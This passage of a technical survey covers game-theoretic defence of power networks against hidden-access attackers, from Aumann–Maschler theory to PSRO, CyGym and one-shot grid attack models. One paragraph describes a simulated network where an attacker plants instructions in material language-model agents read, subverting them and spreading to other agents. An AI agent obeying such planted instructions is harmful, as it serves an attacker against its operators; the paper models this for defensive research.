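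This step moves the opponent's belief from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. More generally, the informed player can split a belief into any set of new beliefs that average to the old one. The most it can achieve by doing so is called the concavification of *u*:

cav *u*(*p*) = max Σ *λ*ₛ *u*(*p*ₛ), where Σ *λ*ₛ *p*ₛ = *p*

Here *λ*ₛ is the probability of moving the belief to *p*ₛ. On a graph, cav *u* is the lowest curve that lies on or above *u* and never bends upwards, so it replaces every dip in *u* with a straight line. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long-run game is cav *u*(*p*).

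The informed player cannot do better because the opponent has only a limited amount to learn. On average, the opponent's next belief about a fixed fact equals the current one, because the possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Renault uses this to show that the expected sum of the squared changes in belief is at most *p*(1 − *p*). Over a long game, the belief must therefore almost stop changing. After that, the informed player plays nearly the same way in every state and can earn little more than *u* at the final belief. The average of *u* over the possible final beliefs is at most cav *u*(*p*).

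With two states, the average payoff over *T* stages exceeds cav *u*(*p*) by at most 2*M*√(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*T*, where *M* is the largest payoff in absolute value. If *M* is 100 MW and *p* is 0.5, the bound is 10 MW after 100 stages. Few attackers will strike a power company that many times, so the long-run value may be a poor estimate for a real campaign unless the average payoff converges much faster than the bound guarantees.

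### Bluffing with low access

In the North and South example, the long-run loss depends on whether a low-access attacker can pretend to have high access. We first consider the case where it can't. Aumann and Maschler's model gives the informed player the same moves in every state, so we let a low-access attacker attempt North at a penalty. Any penalty of at least 62.5 MW makes bluffing worthless in the long run.

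To hide its access, the attacker must then play the same way with either level, which means always striking South. The utility will defend South, so hiding causes no loss. If the attacker uses its access freely, it causes a loss of 37.5 MW a night with high access and none with low access. The straight line between these results is 37.5*p*, so the average loss tends to 18.75 MW at *p* = 0.5, the same as if the utility had known the attacker's access from the beginning.

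For this example, the exact result for any number of nights is easy to work out. The utility again guards North with probability 15/64 on the first night. After a strike on South, it guards South every night until the attacker hits North, and from then on it uses its 5-to-3 odds. For two or more nights, the expected total loss is 18.75*T* + 26.56 MW:

| Nights | Average loss per night (MW) |
|---|---|
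| 1 | 37.50 |
| 2 | 32.03 |
| 3 | 27.60 |
| 10 | 21.41 |
| 100 | 19.02 |
| No limit | 18.75 |

The attacker's secret is worth 26.56 MW in total, however long the campaign lasts. After ten nights the attacker's average is within 3 MW of its limit, so it converges much faster here than the general bound suggests. Renault shows that the informed player's average never rises as the game gets longer.

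Now let a low-access attacker attempt North without penalty. The attempt always fails, but the utility sees only which station the attacker tried, not whether it succeeded. An attacker that plays the same way with either level of access might as well not know which it has. The non-revealing game is therefore the earlier one-strike game in which neither side knows the access level, and its value is

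*u*(*p*) = 6000*p* / (60 + 100*p*)

This curve already bends downwards everywhere, so splitting the belief cannot improve it and the attacker should reveal nothing. At *p* = 0.5 it attempts North with probability 6/11 regardless of its access, and the average loss is 27.3 MW. A high-access attacker that strikes only once would attempt North with probability 3/4, so the high-access attacker here is holding back.

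The low-access attacker wastes more than half its attempts on a station it can't shut down. If it always struck South, though, the utility would work out that its access was low and guard South for good. Bluffing earns it an average of 12.4 MW a night. The high-access attacker gains too, because the utility can never be sure that an attempt on North is serious:

| | High access (MW per night) | Low access (MW per night) | Average at *p* = 0.5 |
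|---|---|---|---|
| Low-access attackers cannot fake an attempt on North | 37.5 | 0 | 18.75 |
| They can, and the utility does not see results | 42.1 | 12.4 | 27.3 |

A utility would normally notice the loss of 100 MW, so the second row fits better if the damage is discovered only later. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers the general case in which the uninformed player sees signals instead of moves. A strategy is then non-revealing only if the signals have the same probabilities in every state. If the utility can see results, an attempt on an unguarded North always reveals the attacker's access level, since it succeeds with high access and fails with low access. To reveal nothing, the attacker must strike South every time, which brings the long-run loss back to 37.5*p*. At even odds, prompt and reliable damage reports would reduce this utility's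 loss by about 8.5 MW a night.

### What the utility should keep track of

In the two-night game, the utility would do worse by updating its belief after each strike and using the best one-strike defence for that belief than by ignoring the first strike. It would begin with its 5-to-3 odds, and after a strike on South it would lower its belief to 0.2 and guard South. A high-access attacker that expected this would always strike South first, for 37.5 MW, and then take 100 MW from North. A low-access attacker would get 37.5 MW, and the average loss would be 87.5 MW.

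This defence ignores how the first night's guard affects the attacker's plans, and it also relies on a wrong belief. The figure of 0.2 comes from assuming that a high-access attacker strikes North first three times in four. If every attacker strikes South first, the correct belief is still 0.5. Renault points out that the uninformed player can't calculate its belief without knowing the informed player's strategy, so an optimal defence in the long-run game can't rely on such a belief.

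The alternative is to keep a separate tally for each possible access level. In the game where bluffing is possible, the utility knows which station the attacker attempted each night and where the guard was. It can therefore calculate its average loss so far on the assumption that access is high, and again on the assumption that access is low. At *p* = 0.5, its targets are 42.1 MW for the first tally and 12.4 MW for the second. The guard for the next night depends on which targets it has exceeded:

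- If only the high-access tally is too high, guard North with probability 5/8.
- If only the low-access tally is too high, guard South.
- If both are too high by the same amount, guard North with probability 5/11.

If the two excesses differ, the odds lie between these cases. If neither tally is too high, the utility can guard either station. The method comes from David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability, which shows when a player can steer several averages towards a target region at once. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that it gives the uninformed player an optimal strategy in Aumann and Maschler's game. This strategy keeps both averages close to their targets in the long run, whatever the attacker does. The guaranteed margin shrinks slowly, and in this example Blackwell's bound still allows an expected overshoot of 20 MW after 100 nights.

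The tallies work because the long-run average is computed from nightly losses. Castellon Koltun and colleagues study goals that depend on long-run behaviour in other ways, such as keeping the frequency of some event above a threshold. The informed player still needs to reveal information only once, at the beginning, to secure the best result it can guarantee. But the uninformed player has no nightly losses to add up. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a reply for it that depends on its belief, which it can work out only if it knows the opponent's strategy. A single defence that works against every strategy may not exist, and they give examples in which the game has no value.

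### When access can change

The theory so far assumes that the attacker's access never changes. According to the 2012 paper *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, Renault extended the theory to a hidden state that changes at random and found a long-run value with a very similar description. For instance, a company that changes its passwords from time to time could take high access away from an intruder without knowing the intruder had it.

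In such games, the attacker may need to reveal information repeatedly. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) analyses a game with two states and very short gaps between stages. Even if the attacker reveals nothing, the defender's belief drifts towards the long-run proportion of time spent in each state. The attacker hides its information while the belief is in a favourable range. When the belief is about to enter a range where hiding would give a poor payoff, the attacker reveals just enough to avoid that range. It can hold the belief at the edge for a while and then, at a random moment, make it jump to the other side of the range.

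Only the simpler patterns occur in the North and South example. If the attacker can bluff, hiding its access works well whatever the defender believes, so it never reveals anything. If it cannot bluff, it should use high access whenever that is available, and the average loss tends to 37.5 MW times the proportion of nights on which access is high.

Real intruders gain access by their own efforts. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) allows for this by letting the informed player's moves change the state. That player then needs to know only the current state, the number of stages left and the opponent's belief. The uninformed player again doesn't need a belief and instead keeps a regret vector, which records, for each possible state, the negative of the worst future loss it is prepared to accept. In the two-night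 example, the utility starts with worst losses of 114.06 MW for high access and 14.06 MW for low access. After a first strike on South, these fall to 100 MW and zero. The utility updates the numbers using only the moves it has seen, so it doesn't need to guess how the attacker chose them.

Li and colleagues tried this on a three-stage game in which the roles are reversed. An administrator knows whether a system is vulnerable and chooses between high-level and low-level maintenance, while an attacker who can't see the system's condition decides whether to attack. At the start, the administrator chooses high-level maintenance with probability 0.19 if the system is vulnerable, and never if it isn't. High-level maintenance therefore reveals that the system was vulnerable, but it also helps to fix the problem. Afterwards, the attacker puts the chance that the system is still vulnerable at only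 20%, so what it has just learned is probably already out of date. The attacker attacks about two times in three at every stage, whatever maintenance it has seen.

The game is worth −3.47 to the administrator, and the average over 1,000 simulated games was −3.42. This confirms that the calculated strategies perform as they should within the model, but it isn't evidence about how real attackers behave.

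Kartik and Nayyar go further by letting both players' moves change the state and by letting the less-informed player see possibly only noisy signals instead of its opponent's moves. The better-informed player has an equilibrium strategy that depends on the current state and on the belief about the state that the players' shared information supports. At each stage, this player chooses a rule that sets the probability of each move in every possible state, including states it knows are not the current one. It needs the full rule because the opponent interprets a move by considering how likely that move would have been in each state.

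Both results have important gaps for the utility. Li and colleagues provide a strategy for the uninformed player, but in their game that player's moves can't change the state, so the utility could never remove an intruder or reduce its access. Kartik and Nayyar's model allows this, but their method calculates a strategy only for the better-informed side, which here is the attacker.

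## How the defence is computed on larger networks

The games so far have been small enough to solve by hand. A utility with 100 stations and ten guards could post the guards in more than 17 trillion ways on a single night. Exact methods find the best defence in the model but soon run out of memory or time as networks grow. Approximate methods can handle networks of thousands of computers, but with much weaker guarantees.

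### Linear programming

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums. To solve a one-move zero-sum game this way, the defender needs the whole table of losses. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability of defence *i*, *L*(*i*, *j*) the loss when it meets attack *j*, and *v* the worst expected loss. The program is

minimise *v*, subject to Σ *x*ᵢ *L*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *v* for every attack *j*

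where the sum runs over *i* and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. For North and South, the limits are 100(1 − *g*) ≤ *v* and 60*g* ≤ *v*. The smallest *v* that satisfies both is 37.5, at *g* = 5/8.

The computed defence is exact, but the table it requires may be too big to write down. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) builds test games from public data, including one with 23 infrastructure sites and five police stations in Manhattan's Chinatown. A Stackelberg defence took 0.03 seconds to compute when each patrol covered a single site, and 838 seconds when patrols could cover several sites and every combination needed its own row. These games are general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so they need a series of linear programs instead of one. As patrols get longer, the number of possible routes grows so fast that computing the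 table becomes impractical.

For a game tree, much of the table is redundant. Suppose the utility's alarm system can raise ten different alerts, and the utility must choose between guarding North and South after each. A complete plan specifies one choice for each alert, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. The sequence form replaces plans with sequences, which list a player's own moves on the way to each point in the tree. The utility has only 21 sequences, two for each alert and an empty one for the start.

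The unknowns in the new program are the probabilities *r* that the player makes all the moves in each sequence, as far as its own choices determine this. The empty sequence has *r* = 1, and at each decision the values for the possible next moves must add up to the value for the sequence that led there. Horák and Bošanský (2016), in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, give the rule for recovering the odds:

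probability of move *a* = *r*(*σa*) / *r*(*σ*)

where *σ* is the sequence so far and *σa* is the same sequence with *a* added. In the two-night game with an even prior, the utility guards South on the first night with probability 49/64. If it then sees a strike on North, it guards North with probability 5/8. The longer sequence has *r* = 49/64 × 5/8, and dividing by 49/64 gives back 5/8.

The sequence form is as exact as the table, provided that the players have perfect recall. In the two-night game, it reduces the utility's 32 complete plans to 11 sequences. With three nights, it reduces about 2.1 million plans to 43 sequences. The number of sequences still grows with the tree, because each night has four possible combinations of guard and target. The utility has about 700,000 sequences with ten nights and 733 billion with twenty.

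### Regret minimisation

Another approach simulates two players who play the game many times and adjust the probabilities of their moves after each round. A move's regret is how much more a player would have gained in total by always making that move instead of playing as they did. With regret matching, a player ignores moves with negative regret and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret.

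Suppose both sides of the North and South game start with even odds. The utility expects to lose 40 MW and would have lost only 30 by guarding North, so in the next round it always guards North. The attacker would have gained by striking North, so it always strikes there. After that round, the attacker would have done better by striking South, so it moves most of its strikes there. The odds keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium. If the utility uses its average odds from *T* rounds, it expects to lose at most 37.5 + 200/√*T* MW, whatever the attacker does. After 10,000 rounds, this bound is within 2 MW of the best possible 37.5 MW.

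Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, extends regret minimisation to game trees. It keeps separate regrets for each information set, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead play there if the player were trying to reach it. A player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at these sets, so the method can limit the total by reducing the regret at each set separately. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

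Counterfactual regret minimization stores only a few numbers for each decision. In 2015, a variant essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game far too large for a linear program. But the method still has to work through the game tree, so a long campaign against a utility remains difficult to compute. Its guarantee of approaching an optimal defence applies to the average strategy over all iterations, and the strategy from the last iteration may be poor.

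Researchers often test such methods on tables of random numbers. Krever and colleagues found that regret matching and double oracle (described below) both converged faster on games built from real data than on randomised versions, so results on random tables may be a poor guide to how well a method would work for a utility.

### Value iteration over beliefs

In a one-sided game, where the attacker sees everything except the defender's current move, the defender does not have to search the game tree. Its belief about the attacker's access level summarises the history, so it can compute a value for each belief instead of a decision for each history.

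Although there are infinitely many beliefs, the value is made up of straight-line segments. A complete defence has one worst loss for each access level, and the belief only determines how to weight these losses, so a plot of the defence's expected loss against the belief is a straight line. Always guarding South gives the line 100*p*, and the 5-to-3 odds give a flat line at 37.5 MW. The utility chooses the defence whose line is lowest at its current belief, so the value is min(100*p*, 37.5). The formula for the two-night game has three lines because three defences are each best for some range of beliefs.

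Horák and Bošanský study a team of pursuers hunting an evader who can see where they are. They prove that finitely many defences are enough for any fixed number of stages, so the value consists of finitely many straight pieces. Their algorithm starts with no stages left and adds one at a time, solving a linear program for the players' next moves with the previous values as payoffs. In a game with no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.95, each added stage reduces the largest possible error by at least 5%, so 45 stages reduce it about tenfold.

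Horák and Bošanský describe this as the first algorithm that provably converges to the value of such a pursuit game. However, it computes the value at every belief, which wastes computation on many beliefs that would never arise in play.

The heuristic search value iteration of Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value, and concentrates on the beliefs that matter for closing the gap between them at the starting belief. In terms of losses, each defence found so far gives a straight line over the beliefs, and the upper bound at any belief is the lowest of these lines. The lower bound comes from drawing straight lines between points where a minimum loss is already known. The value is concave in the belief, so it cannot fall below these lines.

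In the two-night game with a prior of 0.5, suppose the utility starts with only three facts about the second night: playing its 5-to-3 odds keeps the average loss to at most 37.5 MW, the loss is zero if access is certainly low, and the loss is 37.5 MW if access is certainly high. The second night's loss then has an upper bound of 37.5 MW and a lower bound of 37.5*p* MW, where *p* is the probability that access is high. Adding the first night gives a total between 56.25 and 75 MW.

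The algorithm next computes how the attacker would play the first night if the upper bound were correct. A high-access attacker would strike North three times in four, so a strike on South would reduce the belief to 0.2. At that belief the second-night bounds are far apart, at 7.5 and 37.5 MW, so the algorithm solves the second night there. This gives a loss of 20 MW and a new defence, guarding South every time. With the new line and the new point, both bounds for the whole game become 64.06 MW, so the search ends.

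Larger games need many such passes. Each pass follows the defender's move and signal that lead to the belief with the largest excess gap, then updates the bounds on the way back. Gaps can be larger at later stages because the discount reduces their effect on the start. The search stops when the gap at the starting belief is below a chosen tolerance. This always happens eventually in discounted one-sided games, and the resulting defence is within that tolerance of the best possible against every attacker in the model.

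### The lateral-movement game

The belief must contain a probability for every state, which becomes a problem when the state is a list of the computers an attacker controls. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* addresses this with a hidden-access version of Kamdem, Kamhoua and colleagues' power-company game, in which an intruder moves from computer to computer.

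The attacker starts at one node of a network and wants to reach another. At each stage, it chooses a complete route to the target from any node it controls, while the defender places a decoy on one connection. If the route avoids the decoy, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends. If the route meets the decoy, the attacker incurs a higher cost on that connection, keeps the nodes it has reached, and chooses a new route. The defender learns of the detection and can move the decoy. The game is zero-sum because the payoff is the attacker's total cost, which the attacker minimises and the defender maximises.

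With *n* nodes there are 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 possible states, counting all those in which the attacker has reached the target as one. The compact method replaces the full belief with one probability for each node, namely the chance that the attacker controls it:

| Nodes | Probabilities in the full belief | Probabilities in the compact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 257 | 10 |
| 11 | 513 | 11 |
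| 17 | 32,769 | 17 |

The compact belief keeps the probability that the attacker controls each node but loses the probabilities of particular combinations. For example, if the attacker has an even chance of controlling each of two nodes, it might always control both or neither, or always exactly one. The method lets the attacker choose whichever full belief suits it best, as long as the probabilities for the separate nodes are correct. This can only lower the defender's value, so the compact value never overstates what the defender can guarantee.

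The compact method also combines the attacker's strategies, because a smaller belief would not help much if each stage still required a decision for every state. It keeps only the total probability of each route and the probability that the attacker takes that route while controlling each node. The bounds need a further shortcut, because 17 separate probabilities have 2¹⁷ extreme combinations. These do not all have to be listed, because an attacker who controls more nodes never faces a higher cost.

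On a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory, the original method ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 nodes. The compact method solved networks with 17 nodes using less than 1 GB. The original method was competitive and sometimes faster on small networks, but the compact method scaled better by orders of magnitude. In 100 random games at each size from five to ten nodes, where both methods could finish, the compact method's value was at most 1% below the original method's upper bound.

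No comparable check exists for 17 nodes, because the original method cannot solve games of that size. The convergence proof requires a discount, which this game lacks. Convergence still seems likely because the game must end after finitely many stages, but it remains unproved. A network of 17 computers is also very small for a power company, although each node in a model could represent a group of similar machines.

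When neither side sees everything, a single belief no longer summarises the game. In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) convert such a game into an equivalent one that the same kind of search can handle, and prove that the search reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) and *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) address the same problem.

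### Learning the values from play

All these methods need the rules of the game in advance, including the transition probabilities. If a utility has only a simulator, it can learn from simulated play instead. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994 and some studies of power grids use, is a learning version of Shapley's recursion. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *i*, *j*) of the total future loss when the players choose moves *i* and *j* in state *s*. After each simulated move, it updates the estimate:

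*Q*(*s*, *i*, *j*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *i*, *j*) + *α* [ *L* + *γ* val *Q*(*s′*) ]

Here *L* is the loss that has just occurred, *s′* is the next state, *γ* is the discount factor and *α* is the learning rate, which sets how far one observation moves the estimate. As before, "val" means the value of the one-move game in the table for that state.

Suppose *γ* is 1, *α* is 0.1, and the utility has already learned that the control network is worth 37.5 MW. In the office network, the entry for an attacker who takes the unwatched main route starts at zero. It rises to 3.75 after one observation and 7.1 after two, and comes within 10% of 37.5 after 22. The unwatched back route works only half the time, so its entry would keep fluctuating around 18.75 unless the learning rate *α* fell over time.

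With a discount factor below one, the estimates converge to the correct values if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace and the players keep trying every pair of moves in every state. Convergence can take a very long time. Lye and Wing's full model of a small network has about 4 billion states, so with three moves for each side the table would have 36 billion entries. Minimax-Q also assumes that both players see the current state, so it doesn't apply when access levels are hidden.

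### Growing a pool of strategies

In the double-oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, each player starts with a small pool of strategies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these pools. It then searches all possible strategies for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, and adds any improvement to that player's pool. It repeats these steps until neither player can improve.

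Give the utility a third station that supplies 20 MW, and start with one strategy on each side:

| Round | Defences in the pool | Attacks in the pool | Loss within the pool (MW) | Loss from the best of all attacks (MW) | Loss under the best of all defences (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | North | North, South | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | North, South | North, South | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

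The last two columns give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the full game. The bounds are equal in the third round, so the equilibrium for the two pools is also an equilibrium of the full game. The third station never enters either pool. Leaving out strategies can save far more work in large games, although in the worst case the algorithm has to add every strategy.

Even one best response is hard to find when states are hidden, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Each strategy is a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses a move based on what the player has observed. The algorithm estimates the payoff of each pair of policies by running a simulator, solves the resulting table to get a mixture of policies for each side, and trains a new policy for each side against the other's mixture.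 PSRO loses the guarantee of the double-oracle method because the training may miss the best response.

### CyGym and MetaDOAR

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated company network. The attacker knows which devices it has compromised. The defender sees the devices' configurations and signs of unusual activity, but not which devices are compromised. The defender can scan, clean or upgrade devices, restore the network to an earlier state, or block connections. The case study is Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into US critical infrastructure that US authorities trace back to at least mid-2021.

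CyGym is a general-sum game. The defender loses what the attacker gains from compromised devices, but it also earns points when devices complete useful work and loses points for its security measures. Lanier and Vorobeychik's solver, DOAR, looks for better responses, not necessarily the best ones. It searches for a good move on each device and then combines these moves, so it can miss a pair of moves that are useful only together.

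Against the attack that DOAR computed, the average payoffs were:

| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by DOAR | 1,328 | −14.7 |
| None | 1,274 | −38.4 |
| Scan every 7 days and reset everything every 30 | 840 | −442.2 |

The computed defence is the best of the three for the defender, but it also gives the attacker more than no defence does, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. The fixed routine hurts the attacker most, but it interrupts so much work that the defender would be better off doing nothing. Against that routine, an attacker who moved at random earned 1,044 points and the computed attack earned 840, so the computed attack isn't the best reply to every defence. These results all come from a simulator, CyGym, which *CSLE* lists among the platforms that nobody has validated on practical use cases.

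Considering every device at every step becomes slow as the network grows. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) adds a filter called MetaDOAR, which scores each device and lets the player act only on those with the highest scores. The number of devices allowed grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a player on a network of 10,000 devices considers only four at a time. MetaDOAR also stores earlier evaluations and reuses them when the relevant part of the network appears unchanged.

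If the filter never reduces a player's payoff by more than Δ in a single decision, the total loss from filtering is at most Δ/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. The experiments used *γ* = 0.99, so a loss of one point per decision could total 100 points. The bound assumes that everything else works perfectly, and nobody has measured Δ for these networks.

In tests on networks of 10 to 10,000 devices, MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff per device at every size. With 1,000 devices, it scored 0.140 and DOAR scored 0.070. With 10,000, the scores were 0.010 and 0.006. Some competing methods ran out of memory at 20,000 devices, while MetaDOAR's memory use stayed around 1.4 GB. Each result comes from only two random starting points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

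The reported payoffs are hard to interpret because they are averaged across the two players. The paper defines its game as zero-sum, which would make this average always zero. But CyGym isn't zero-sum, so a higher average could mean a better defence, a more successful attack or both. The experiments are good evidence that the method can run on large networks, but they don't show how well the resulting defence would work against a new attacker.

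### Which payoffs to simulate

Every entry in a PSRO table requires many runs of the simulator. With 21 policies on each side there are 441 pairs, so even four runs per pair means 1,764 in total. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) reduce the number of runs with Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, which simulates some entries and predicts the rest.

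A group of small neural networks, trained on every payoff simulated so far, makes the predictions. The method solves many plausible versions of the table to estimate how often each policy appears in equilibrium. It then simulates the entries that have a high equilibrium probability and for which the networks' predictions differ widely. It also picks about 15% of the entries at random, because the networks can fail to distinguish two policies that perform very differently.

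Some of the predictions will be wrong, so the method needs a way to tell which errors matter. In the standard bound, a player's possible gain from deviating is at most twice the largest error anywhere in the table. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter one. If *q*ⱼ is the probability that the attacker uses policy *j* and *e*ᵢⱼ is the error in the defender's payoff for the pair (*i*, *j*), then

defender's possible gain ≤ *ε* + 2 × max over *i* of Σ *q*ⱼ |*e*ᵢⱼ|

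The sum runs over *j*, and *ε* is the error left by the equilibrium solver. An attack with *q*ⱼ = 0 adds nothing to the sum, no matter how wrong its payoffs are. A similar bound holds for the attacker, with the errors weighted by the defender's probabilities. Neither bound requires the game to be zero-sum.

In the example with three stations, the equilibrium uses only North and South. The utility still needs to know what would happen if the attacker struck the third station while the guard was at North or South, since that might be a better attack. It also needs to know how well guarding the third station would work against strikes on the other two. The only irrelevant entry is the one where both sides choose the third station. In general, if the pools contain *m* defences and *n* attacks, and the equilibrium uses *k* and *l* of them, the number of relevant entries is

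*ml* + *nk* − *kl*

This comes to 8 of the 9 entries for the three stations. For a 21-by-21 table, it is 80 of the 441 entries if each side uses two policies at equilibrium, and 360 if each uses twelve. The saving therefore depends mainly on how many policies the two sides use.

Lanier and colleagues tested the method on two artificial general-sum games with 21 strategies per side. One has a simple payoff formula, and the other is Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. In each of twelve rounds, the method could pay for only 5% of the table. The results are the remaining exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range, so lower is better:

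| Method | Simulator runs | Simple game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random choice of entries | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Simulate every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method clearly outperforms the alternatives with the same budget. In the simple game, it matches full simulation with a third of the runs, as the difference between 0.024 and 0.036 could be due to chance. Full simulation is still better in Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium uses many strategies. About 62% of the improvement over random choice comes from predicting the missing payoffs, and the rest from choosing which entries to simulate.

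The tightest version of the new bound averaged a quarter of the standard one, but calculating it requires the true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues also provide a certificate that a utility could compute in practice. It assumes that every unsimulated entry has the highest possible payoff for a player who switches to it. The certificate is useful only with precise measurements. In their example with 30 policies per side, four runs per entry leave a margin of about half the payoff range, and reducing this to 5% takes about 512 runs per entry.

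The method was also tried on CyGym and on a new game set in a network of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker can plant instructions in material that an agent reads, which may make the agent serve the attacker's goals while it still completes its normal work. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to others. The defender can audit an agent, give it new instructions, reset it or cut it off from the network. An audit gives only a noisy signal, and the attacker doesn't see resets, so neither side knows for certain which agents the attacker still controls. The game is general-sum because the two sides value the same tasks differently.

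On both networks, the new method found the least exploitable strategies when the budget was smallest. In the game with language-model agents, one well-chosen entry was as useful as four chosen at random. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the new method had no real advantage, because random variation between runs was larger than the differences between policies.

### Attackers outside the pool

Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability on CyGym and the network of language-model agents within fixed pools of six or seven policies per side. A score of zero means that neither side can gain by switching to another policy in its pool, but an attack outside the pool might still do better.

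Exploitability within the pool can be misleading, as the three-station example shows. In the first round, the defender can only guard North and the attacker can only strike North. Neither side has an alternative, so exploitability within the pool is zero. Once the attacker can choose any station, it strikes South and gains 60 MW. The certificate for Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling has the same limitation, because it covers only the policies in the table. A linear program with the complete table, or a belief search that has closed its bounds, covers every attacker strategy the model allows.

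PSRO looks for attackers outside its current set by training new ones. If a new attacker does better against the defence, its extra gain is a lower limit on how exploitable the defence is. When training finds no better attack, the defence may be sound, or the learning may have become stuck. For example, DOAR could have missed an attack that needs two devices at once, and MetaDOAR could have filtered out the device that mattered. A utility could estimate exploitability better by freezing its defence and training several new attackers against it with different methods, though the largest gain they found would still be a lower limit.

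Even an exact equilibrium would not guarantee a limit on the defender's losses in CyGym or the game with language-model agents, because neither is zero-sum. The attacker might have another strategy that is equally good for itself and much worse for the defender, as in Korzhyk and colleagues' game with one guard and three targets. A utility company could get this guarantee from the same simulator by setting the attacker's payoff equal to the defender's loss and solving that zero-sum game instead. The resulting defence might be more cautious than necessary, and the guarantee would still depend on finding the strongest attacks.

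## How staged models compare with one-shot attack models

Staged games take much more computing than one-shot models, so a modeller needs to know what they add. In a one-shot model, the usual alternative, the attacker moves once, and the defender makes at most one decision before the attack and one after. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection*, most methods for finding a grid's critical lines assume a one-shot attack, although an attack in several stages can do more damage.

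### The main one-shot models

The simplest one-shot model is a larger version of the table for North and South. Paul and Ni built one for the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard test grid, in *A Study of Linear Programming and Reinforcement Learning for One-Shot Game*. (A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.) They simulated cutting all the lines at each bus in turn and chose six buses as possible targets. The attacker picks two of the six to strike, the defender picks two to protect, and neither sees the other's choice. The payoff is the generation lost, including losses when other lines later overload and fail. Striking buses 6 and 12 cuts generation by 114.75 MW if both are unprotected, but by only 29.70 MW if the defender is protecting bus 6.

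Cutting more lines can cause less damage. The grid loses 70.49 MW when the lines at bus 6 are cut, but only 30 MW when those at buses 6 and 8 are cut together, possibly because the extra cuts stop the overloads from spreading.

Paul and Ni used linear programming to find the probabilities with which each side chooses its actions. These probabilities are unreliable because the labels on their payoff table appear to be swapped. For example, the table lists a loss of 58.8 MW when the attacker strikes buses 2 and 6 and the defender protects buses 8 and 12, but in their simulations that is the loss from striking buses 8 and 12. This apparent mistake does not affect the model's design, in which the attacker cannot choose the order of its strikes and the defender cannot respond to them.

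*Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure* (Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf, 2014) models the spread of damage in more detail. The attacker and defender each choose a set of nodes once. The attacker destroys its chosen nodes unless the defender has hardened them, and power then takes the shortest remaining routes from generators to customers. A line fails if its new load is more than (1 + *α*) times its original load, where *α* is the spare capacity. Power reroutes after each round of failures until no more lines fail. The attacker's payoff is the number of customer nodes cut off from every generator.

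Shakarian and colleagues tested this cascading-failure game on a model of the Italian high-voltage grid with 310 nodes. They computed a minimax defence with the double-oracle method, using approximate best responses, and compared it with hardening the busiest nodes. The two defences did about equally well against the minimax attack. When the attacker chose its targets to exploit the simpler defence, that defence lost 15.6 more nodes on average. The reported p-values are as high as 0.29, so chance could explain some of the difference. Another plausible reason is that some nodes carry little power but still cause a large outage when they fail.

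The cascade in this game has many steps, but neither player can act during it, so the operator cannot disconnect a few customers early to save the rest.

Defender-attacker-defender models add a response. One example is the game of alternating moves in *Security Assessment of Electricity Distribution Networks under DER Node Compromises*, where the attacker takes over several unsecured solar panels or other small generators at the same moment. The operator then adjusts the others and disconnects customers where necessary. If *u* is the operator's choice of what to secure, *a* the attack and *r* the response, the value of the game is

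min over *u* of max over *a* of min over *r* of *L*(*u*, *a*, *r*)

In a one-shot model, the operator knows that the attacker can reach any unsecured generator, up to a fixed number, so it has nothing to learn about the attacker's access. It also has no reason to keep anything in reserve, because the attack is over by the time it responds.

### Three rounds against one

Cremers and colleagues compared a staged game with a one-shot version of the same game. They used the IEEE 33-bus system, a small distribution network that supplies 3.715 MW. It has 32 lines in normal use and five spare lines that the operator can connect after a fault. The connected lines must never form a loop.

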